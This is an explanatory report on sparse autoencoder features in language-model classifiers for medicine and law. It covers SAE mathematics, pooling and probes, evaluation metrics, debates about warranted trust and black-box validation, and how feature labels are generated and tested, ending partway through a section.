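# Can interpretable sparse autoencoder features justify trust in language model classifiers in medicine and law?

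## What is a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of answers, usually with a probability. In a hospital, it might use a discharge summary to estimate the chance that the patient will die within 30 days. In a law firm, it might label a contract clause "indemnity" or "not indemnity". Many classifiers are built on a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text. An early clinical example, *ClinicalBERT* (2019), pairs a language model trained on clinical notes with a single linear layer that converts the model's internal representation of a patient's notes into a risk of readmission within 30 days.

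The representation is a list of several hundred numbers, and no doctor can tell from it whether the risk comes from the patient's kidneys or from the way the ward formats its notes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a few active *features* that people can try to label, such as "acute kidney failure" or "section heading". A classifier built on SAE features either uses them to make its decision or shows them to the person who has to check the decision. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of insight is crucial for trust, safety and accountability in medicine and law. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how researchers obtain the features and where in the classifier they sit.

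### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2, a family of Google models common in SAE research, has 26 layers in its smallest version and 42 in the next size up. Each layer adds to every token's vector. Part of what it adds comes from other tokens' vectors, through a mechanism called attention, and part comes from a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes each token separately. After a few layers, the vector for "failure" in "acute kidney failure" differs a good deal from the one in "failure to attend".

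An *activation* is the vector a language model computes for one token at one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies small models, whose activations have 512 or 1,024 numbers. Larger models have longer activations.

An SAE attaches to the model at one chosen point. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a free collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, each trained at one of three points in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream, which is the running total passed up to the next layer. An SAE's features describe only the activation at the point where it attaches, so a concept that first takes shape in layer 20 cannot appear among the features of an SAE at layer 5.

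### Why single neurons mix concepts

Researchers loosely call each position in an activation vector a neuron. Most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they stand for more than one thing, which makes it hard to interpret an activation one number at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

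The leading explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. If concept $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the activation is the sum of all the $a_i \mathbf{d}_i$. A space of $n$ dimensions can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. So a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons, though they interfere with each other somewhat, and many concepts then contribute to each neuron's activation.

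*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours represented in two dimensions. Suppose the three colour directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of an activation with the red direction measures how much red it contains. Pure red gives a reading of 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue, so setting negative readings to zero leaves the right answer. Red and green together give 0.5 each and −1 for blue, so the same rule leaves the right two colours at half strength. All three together cancel out, and every reading is zero. Two dimensions can therefore represent three colours as long as the colours seldom occur together.

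That condition is plausible for language, because a large corpus covers many concepts and a single sentence covers very few. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of rarity in small networks trained on synthetic data, with five concepts and two dimensions to represent them. When the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

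These are toy networks, and the same paper warns that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Lieberum and colleagues are also cautious about real language models, writing that several lines of evidence suggest that a significant fraction of the models' activations are sparse sums of meaningful directions. The remaining fraction matters later in this report.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

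An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long vector that is nearly all zeros, and a decoder, which turns that vector back into something close to the activation. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

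$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a template, and the encoder measures how well the activation matches it. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The resulting value in position $i$ is the *strength* of feature $i$ on this token. Column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths. The two $\mathbf{b}$ vectors are constants, also learned during training.

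Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small, averaged over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is a penalty for using features, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. Early SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, took $S$ to be the sum of all the strengths (the L1 penalty). This penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active. Two newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries for each token, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty term. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any entry below its threshold to zero, and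 its penalty is based on the number of features that remain active.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, which ranges from thousands of features to millions. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on 200,000 hospital notes, with 64 features active on any token. The Gemma Scope dictionaries have from about 16,000 features to about a million. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

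The loss rewards only close reconstruction from few features. Researchers hope that the features that do this best are also concepts that people recognise, and often they seem to be, but the loss does not guarantee it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, make the related point that superposition, even if it is real, does not ensure that a given dictionary recovers the concepts a researcher has in mind. The features also have no labels after training. Another language model usually writes them, based on texts in which the feature is strongly active.

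The reconstruction is also never exact. The difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the *reconstruction error*, and it contains whatever the dictionary missed. In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation at one layer. Its ability to predict text fell to the level they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A list of features can therefore leave out information that the model uses.

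### From features to a decision

The encoder produces one long vector for every token. A discharge note of 2,000 tokens with Mu and Chen's dictionary yields about 16 million numbers, fewer than 1 percent of them above zero. A classifier needs one vector for the whole note, and *pooling* is the step that produces it. Gallifant and colleagues add up the strengths of each feature over all the tokens:

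$$\mathbf{F} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

They also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features of each token before adding. Either way, the pooled vector has one entry per feature and doesn't record where in the note or in what order the features were active. A plain sum also grows with repetition, so a heading that the template prints twelve times is counted twelve times, compared with once for a diagnosis that the doctor mentions once.

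*Binarising* removes that last effect. Each entry becomes 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the classifier receives only whether each feature was present. Gallifant and colleagues found that binarising the full sum did about as well as the best of their strongest-features variants, and they made it the default. Their formula sets the threshold at 1, but in their discussion they describe a feature as active when it is above zero. This small difference changes which features an auditor would see listed as present.

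The last step is *logistic regression*, one of the oldest classifiers in statistics. It gives every feature a weight $w_i$, multiplies, adds, and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i F_i \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The bias $b$ is the score of a text with no active features. The classifier returns "yes" if the probability $p$ exceeds a threshold the user chooses. In the pipeline of Gallifant and colleagues, training on the task changes only the weights and the bias, not Gemma 2 or its SAEs.

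In an invented example, a classifier predicts whether patients will die within 30 days of discharge, and one patient's pooled vector has three active features.

| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney failure | 2.0 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Walks independently | 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Template heading | 3.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Bias | | | −2.0 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.8** |

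A score of −0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.31. If the hospital follows up every patient above 0.2, it follows up this one. But the two clinical facts cancel exactly, so the patient is above the threshold only because of the heading feature. Without that feature, the score would be −2.0 and the probability 0.12, and the hospital would not follow up.

The heading may have a positive weight because the palliative care team uses that template, so the heading is correlated with death in the training data. At another hospital, with other templates, that correlation would disappear. A *spurious feature* is one that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that may not hold when the classifier is used. Mu and Chen built their method to deal with such signals, including section headers, separators and discharge formatting.

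Training a classifier without the heading would change the other weights and the bias, so its result could differ from the one obtained by deleting the heading from the finished sum in the example. The pooling rule also affects the result. All three strengths exceed 1, so binarising changes each to 1. The same weights would then give a score of −1.9 and a probability of 0.13, which is below the threshold even with the heading included. In practice one would refit the weights after binarising, but the patient's classification can still depend on the pooling rule, which few people would think of as part of the explanation.

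### How researchers measure performance

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when one answer is rare. In the data that Mu and Chen use, about 1,830 of 49,832 notes belong to patients who died within 30 days. A program that always answers "survives" would be right 96 percent of the time but would identify none of the patients who died. Papers in this field often report three other measures, each for a different aspect of performance.

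*AUC* (some papers write AUROC) is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on how the classifier orders the cases, not on the probability values or the threshold.

*F1* does depend on the threshold. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that raise an alarm:

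$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier that predicts deaths with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.3. Four in five of its alarms are false, and it misses two in five deaths. Some papers report *macro F1*, which is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Gallifant and colleagues report macro F1 above 0.8 on tasks such as detecting toxic text, whereas most of the scores in Mu and Chen are between 0.15 and 0.35 and clearly refer only to the deaths. These scores should not be compared directly, because both the metrics and the difficulty of the tasks differ.

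*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 patients a 0.31 probability of death, about 31 of them die. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions of similar probability, measure the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps. Another measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower values are better for both.

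A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on another. One of the ordinary fine-tuned classifiers that Mu and Chen use as a baseline, without an SAE, has an AUC of 0.87, among the best in their results. Its F1 is 0.18 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.33 at a threshold tuned on separate data. Its ECE is 0.39, so its probabilities are off by 39 percentage points on average, in a population where fewer than 4 percent die. This is probably partly because training gives each death far more weight than each survival, to stop the classifier from ignoring the rare outcome, which tends to inflate every probability. Its Brier score is 0.19, while predicting 3.7 percent for everyone would get a better score of about 0.035, if the test notes have the same death rate as the full set. A doctor could reasonably use this classifier to decide whose notes to read first, but an output of 0.4 would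 not justify telling a family that the risk is 40 percent.

### Three ways to put an SAE into a classifier

Papers use "interpretable classifier" for at least three arrangements, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what removing the heading from the worked example would mean in each.

An *SAE probe* is a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, that takes pooled SAE features as its only input. The language model and the SAE stay fixed. Gallifant and colleagues use this pipeline, and Mu and Chen include a version of it as a baseline. Removing the heading feature removes one term from the sum that gives the score, so its effect on the score is exact. The list of contributions is also complete, because nothing else enters the sum. But the list doesn't explain why the encoder gave the heading feature a strength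 of 3.0 on this note, which depends on every layer of the language model below the SAE. It also leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, because the probe never receives it.

In *inspection*, the language model makes the decision and the SAE serves as an instrument for looking inside. The classifier might be an ordinary fine-tuned model like the readmission predictor of 2019, or a chat model that answers a yes-or-no question. There is no weight of +0.4 to look up here, because many layers of further computation lie between the heading feature and the answer. An investigator can instead subtract the feature's contribution from the activation of every token,

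$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

run the remaining layers again, and see how far the answer moves. This is *ablation*. Cunningham and colleagues did it for a feature that is active on apostrophes and found that the model's score for a following "s" fell more than its score for any other token, as one would expect for words like "let's". There is a cheaper estimate called *attribution*, which needs no separate run for each feature. The formula leaves the reconstruction error where it was. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain why that matters: if the investigator swaps in the SAE's reconstruction instead, the measured change mixes the effect of the feature with the damage from everything the SAE missed.

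It is easy to mistake an SAE probe for an inspection of the original model. Suppose a hospital runs a fine-tuned language model and shows doctors the top features of an SAE probe trained on the same notes. Those features help explain the probe's predictions, but the hospital's model is a different classifier and may agree with the probe on most patients for different reasons. Lamsiyah and colleagues state the general rule that the usefulness of features in a classifier does not establish what the original model computes.

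In *feature editing during training*, researchers use the SAE to change what the classifier can learn. Mu and Chen call their version CAST. They insert a trained SAE at one layer of a clinical language model and freeze that layer and everything below it. A separate language model labels each feature three times, and a feature goes on the suppression list only if all three runs class it as a formatting or de-identification artefact with no relation to mortality. The de-identification artefacts are traces of the software that strips names and dates from the notes. CAST then subtracts every feature on the list $A$ from every token:

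$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t - \sum_{j \in A} f_j(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The layers above train on these edited activations. Clinical notes are often longer than the model's input limit (512 tokens for one of the two models, 4,096 for the other), so CAST splits each note into overlapping chunks. It averages the token vectors within each chunk and combines these averages using learned weights. A linear layer then produces the classification.

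The subtraction is the same operation as ablation, but it happens at a different time. Ablating the heading tests what a finished classifier would have done without it. CAST removes the heading before the upper layers are trained, so they have to learn to predict from other information, which may be a better basis. The reconstruction error is left unchanged here too. Mu and Chen count this as an advantage because it preserves clinical information that the SAE fails to capture, but it also preserves any trace of the template that the SAE fails to capture. Once trained, the upper layers are an ordinary neural network with no table of weights to read, so finding out which features a prediction depends on takes the same tools as inspection. Mu and Chen therefore add a separate attribution step after training, which provides the only evidence of what the classifier ended up using, since the suppression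 list records only what they removed.

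## Why would readable features be a reason for trust?

In the worked example, the list of contributions shows a doctor that a template heading pushed the patient's score over the threshold, which the probability of 0.31 alone would not show. It is less obvious why the list should make her trust the classifier. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues observed in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that researchers in explainable AI often give trust as their main motive but seldom say how explanations are supposed to lead to it. The argument that SAE features justify trust, including in the medical and legal uses that Gallifant and colleagues have in mind, needs at least six premises.

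| Premise | How it could fail in the mortality example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are true | The "acute kidney failure" feature is also active on notes that rule out kidney failure | Texts with and without the concept, checked against the feature |
| The features are stable units | A second SAE, trained on the same activations, has no such feature | Repeated training with other random seeds and dictionary sizes |
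| The features drive the decision | The list describes a probe, while the hospital's own model uses other information | Ablation |
| The classifier performs well enough | The list is accurate, but the AUC is 0.6 | Tests on patients outside the training data |
| People can use what they see to find faults | Nobody realises that the heading belongs to the palliative care team | Experiments with doctors or lawyers |
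| What people saw will hold in use | Another hospital has different templates | Data from other sites and later years |

Any of these premises can be false while the other five are true, and then the list no longer gives the doctor a good reason to rely on the classifier. Being fairly sure of each premise also doesn't justify being fairly sure of all six. With 90 percent confidence in each, the chance that all six are true is 53 percent if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent if they are not.

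Evidence for one premise rarely supports another. Ablation can show that the heading feature changed the answer, but not that a doctor would recognise the heading as a problem. How much evidence is needed also depends on how the SAE is used. In an SAE probe, the features drive the decision by construction, but a hospital that inspects a fine-tuned model has to test whether the features drive that model's decisions.

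Even if a premise is false, the classifier may rank patients very well for reasons that nobody can read, and the hospital might still rely on the classifier's test results. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether those results would be enough to justify trust.

### Trust and warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues separate trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model. In their account, a person trusts a model when she believes it can keep a particular *contract* and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract is a specific behaviour, such as ranking patients correctly by risk or not discriminating by race. They insist on stating the contract explicitly because a model can be trustworthy for one contract and not for another.

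Trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the model may deserve the trust, but the trust is unwarranted because it would be just as strong if the model were worse. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

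A list of clinical-sounding features could easily raise trust just by looking professional, as a polished interface can. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation can be persuasive and still provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy it really is, and measure their trust again. For example, researchers could shuffle the weights of the mortality classifier. The list would pass the test only if doctors then trusted the classifier less because they noticed, say, that walking independently now raised the predicted risk of death.

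In this account, warranted trust can be extrinsic or intrinsic. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour and is trust in the evaluation. The user trusts that the test data resemble future cases and will continue to, and that the metric measures what the contract promises. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the decision process. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its answer, and that process has to match what she already believes about good reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of believing that a model shouldn't decide by counting commas. "The risk of death should not depend on the template" is a belief of the same kind, and a feature list is a natural place to check it. A layperson with no idea of what should predict death would gain no intrinsic trust from the same list, however clear the labels.

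The two routes can also support each other. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task. An explanation then reveals that it is usually right on one recognisable kind of input, so the user knows when to rely on it even though the model hasn't improved. SAE features might help in this way if they showed which notes a classifier handles badly, though someone would still have to measure its accuracy on those notes.

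### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, rather than black boxes explained by a second model. The second model can't match the black box everywhere, because then it could replace the black box. If it is right about the black box 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

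Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model works. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. A hospital takes a similar risk if it explains its classifier with the features of an SAE probe trained on the same notes.

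Rudin's alternative for this task is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in over 130 factors. Rudin suggests a mandate that would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. So she isn't asking hospitals or courts to accept worse predictions. Her disagreement with people who put accuracy first matters only where a black box performs better, and she had not yet met a high-stakes problem where one did.

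Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. A discharge note has no such columns until someone constructs them. She has also worked with free text, in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data included repair tickets. The most accurate predictors there were sparse models with meaningful features that the team had built over many rounds of work. SAEs are attractive because they might supply such features automatically.

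An SAE probe fits only partly into Rudin's interpretable class. It seems fairest to call it an interpretable model with uninterpretable inputs. Its last step is logistic regression, and the list of contributions is the actual calculation, so her complaint about imitation models doesn't apply. But nobody can check why the encoder gave "acute kidney failure" a strength of 2.0 the way a clerk can check a defendant's age against a birth certificate, because the number comes out of many layers of a language model. The sum may also be too long to read, since Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once, and Mu and Chen's dictionary has 8,192 features.

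Using an SAE to inspect a fine-tuned model is closer to what Rudin criticises, although the SAE imitates the activation at one layer rather than the model's answers. Its reconstruction error, the difference between the real activation and the SAE's copy, is a version of her fidelity problem.

A *concept bottleneck model* is an alternative whose concepts are chosen before training. Its designers list concepts, such as kidney failure and walking independently, and have people mark which notes express each one. They then train a network to score these concepts and compute the answer from the scores alone. The designers can use the marked notes to measure how well the network detects kidney failure before any doctor relies on it. With an SAE probe, the features start out unlabelled, and somebody has to work out afterwards what they respond to. However, annotating the notes is expensive, and the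 designers have to think of every concept the task needs. The scores also still come from an opaque network. If it learns the concepts and the task together, its score for "kidney failure" can pick up other information that helps to predict death.

### Whether reliability is enough

Some authors think it is a mistake to demand explanations. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls their position the "Validation View", which is its common name, and the opposing position the "Explanation View".

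The argument for validation starts with treatments that doctors used without understanding them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. If doctors accept a drug because it did well in good trials, it is hard to see why they should refuse an accurate classifier because nobody can read it. Choosing a less accurate classifier because it is readable could lead to avoidable deaths.

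*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives this view a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for that comes mainly from checks against known solutions and experimental data, robustness analysis, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation.

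Durán and Jongsma also raise an objection to explanation tools that applies directly to SAEs. They argue that making an algorithm transparent means adding a second algorithm to show what the first is doing, but the second is also opaque, so the user has no better reason to believe it. An SAE is itself a trained network, and another language model usually writes its labels. The objection is a good reason not to take a feature list at face value. It is weaker against a list that researchers have tested, because by Durán and Jongsma's own standard, a tool's reliability can justify believing it even if no one can survey its workings.

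Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent in saying that their approach does not require transparency, but elsewhere calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues also doubt the comparison with aspirin, which works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data, and the world they were trained on changes too. In their example, a toxic factory causes severe cancers in one postal district, and an algorithm correctly learns to diagnose doubtful cases there as serious. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still makes the same diagnosis, and patients have surgery they don't need. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

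This seems to be a case where readable features could add to validation. Someone who saw that a classifier relied on the postal district, and knew that the factory had closed, could warn others before the outcome data came in. That would require an accurate feature label and a reader with the right local knowledge.

Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked those with asthma as lower risk than others. This was because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care was saving them. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Supporters of validation can answer that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the hospital should have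 tested the decision it meant to make. That is fair, but someone first has to suspect that a patient who is low risk under standard care may not be safe to send home, and reading the model is one way to find out.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more practical case against explanation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They review the techniques of the time and describe failures that can mislead decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous validation, both inside and outside the institution that built the model, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Their article predates the application of SAEs to language models, so we can't tell from it whether SAE features are better. It also focuses on explanations that support decisions about individual patients. A developer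 who searches thousands of notes for spurious features can tolerate some misleading explanations, but a doctor with one patient and one explanation is much less likely to notice that it is wrong.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues against critics that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Even an approximation can improve a doctor's working understanding of the system, make doctor and AI more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision. Greater joint accuracy is the easiest of these benefits to test and would matter most to a patient. Help with justification is riskier, because a doctor can justify a decision as fluently with a false explanation as with a true one.

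### Reasons owed to patients and litigants

A patient or a defendant may also have a claim to know the reasons for a decision, even if it is accurate. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research consistently finds that disputes over withdrawing treatment arise partly because families aren't told clearly what to expect, or whether doctors are stopping treatment because it won't work or because resources are short. The article also considers the counterargument that a more accurate prediction might outweigh the lack of transparency.

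Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors owe patients an explanation of the treatment, which they can give without explaining the algorithm. They distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. For example, an algorithm may reliably detect that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor may give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Either doctor can explain the choice to the parents without knowing how the algorithm works. Véliz and colleagues think belief and action are harder to separate. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain judgements about how much pain is worth how many extra months, and neither doctor nor patient can question those judgements if they can't see them.

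The argument for giving reasons seems stronger in court, because a defendant has to be able to contest what counts against him. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to consider it separately, and many may not know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission. Readable models can also help people correct mistakes in the record. If a patient learns that her score depends on her being unable to walk, she can point out that she can.

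Whatever the law requires, the moral claim is to the real reasons for a decision. A defendant who receives plausible features that didn't drive the decision is arguably worse off than one who receives nothing, because he will spend his appeal contesting the wrong thing. The right to reasons therefore supports using SAE features only if they show what drove the decision.

### The case for SAEs in medicine

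Metzger, Patil and colleagues, in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (*JMIR AI*, 2026), apply the argument for trust to SAEs in medicine. They present no experiment. They mostly have in mind language models that suggest diagnoses and treatments, so their proposal is closer to inspection than to an SAE probe. They suggest that if a model recommends an unsafe drug, its features might reveal whether it ignored an allergy in the notes or followed a spurious association from its training data. Developers could then correct the fault before it harmed anyone else. They also hope that models could be examined as medical students are, on how they worked through a case as well as on the final answer.

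The main example is a model concluding that a patient has acute heart failure. Active features for fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart on the X-ray, congestive heart failure and the drug Xarelto would give the conclusion some context. That context would be more meaningful if features for a raised NT-proBNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart) and a weakly pumping heart were also active. Xarelto is a blood thinner that people take for several conditions, so a doctor would have to guess whether its presence on the list is sensible or a warning sign.

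Metzger and colleagues describe SAEs as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", which can suggest how a model might fail but can't show that its recommendation is correct or safe. They say that even SAEs at several layers would not faithfully reconstruct the model's reasoning, so they want hospitals to keep monitoring a model after they deploy it. In terms of the six premises, they expect features to help people find faults, and they rely on other evidence for performance and behaviour in use.

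Metzger and colleagues also worry about the labels. They assume that doctors will have to write them, which is slow and expensive, on top of the $1,000 to $4,000 they estimate for training a single SAE. Doctors may also disagree. If a feature is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", one doctor might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". These are different diagnoses, distinguished partly by a raised troponin level. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping every reviewer's label, reporting how often reviewers agree, and asking a senior doctor to decide only when a case stays ambiguous.

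## What makes a feature's label a meaningful explanation?

Doctors could hardly label a million features by hand, so most SAE researchers have a language model write the labels. Each label is a hypothesis about its feature. "Acute kidney failure" may describe a feature well, or only on some notes, or not at all. A doctor can't tell which without knowing how the label was tested.

### How a language model labels a feature

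Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline for labelling features. They run a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and list their activation strengths. A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. For a feature active in phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat", Llama wrote that the feature responds to words of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

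A language model also scores each label. It receives the label and a set of new passages, and uses only the label to predict where the feature is active. In *detection*, it predicts whether the feature is active in each passage as a whole. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. The two scores can differ. Suppose a feature is active on the word "failure" only in medical texts, and its label is "the word 'failure'". The label would score well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token, and worse on detection, because it also fits passages about business failure.

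In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues score each label on 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it isn't, so guessing gives about 0.5. A label about feminine pronouns and other signs of a woman's presence scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A vague label about verbs of necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity scored 0.63 on detection and 0.59 on fuzzing. Human ratings of 81 labels broadly agreed with the automatic scores, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

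A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. If it is given only the passages where the feature is most active, it writes concise, specific labels that often don't fit passages where the feature is weakly active. If it is given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, its labels cover more of the feature's activity but can become too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers who also score labels on the strongest passages will not notice this difference.

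### Four tests for a label

A doctor who reads the feature label "acute kidney failure" could reasonably interpret it in at least four ways, and each interpretation needs its own test.

| Test | What should be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | If the feature is active on a note, the note describes acute kidney failure | Read notes on which the feature is active |
| Sensitivity | If a note describes acute kidney failure, the feature is active on it | Collect such notes independently and run the SAE on them |
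| Output effect | The feature changes the model's output in a way that fits the label | Remove or strengthen the feature |
| Expert agreement | A kidney specialist would sort the notes in the same way | Ask specialists to sort notes without seeing the feature |

How much each test matters depends on how the reader uses the list. A doctor relies on precision when she sees the label and concludes that the note mentions kidney failure, and on sensitivity when she notices that the label is missing and concludes that the patient's kidneys are fine.

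### Why good scores can hide missed cases

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 notes describe kidney failure. The feature is active on 62 notes, 60 of which describe kidney failure. Its precision is 60 out of 62, or 97 percent, and its sensitivity is 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. The labelling model receives only notes on which the feature is active, so it never receives the 40 kidney failure notes that the feature misses. Nearly all the notes it does receive describe kidney failure, so the label looks perfect.

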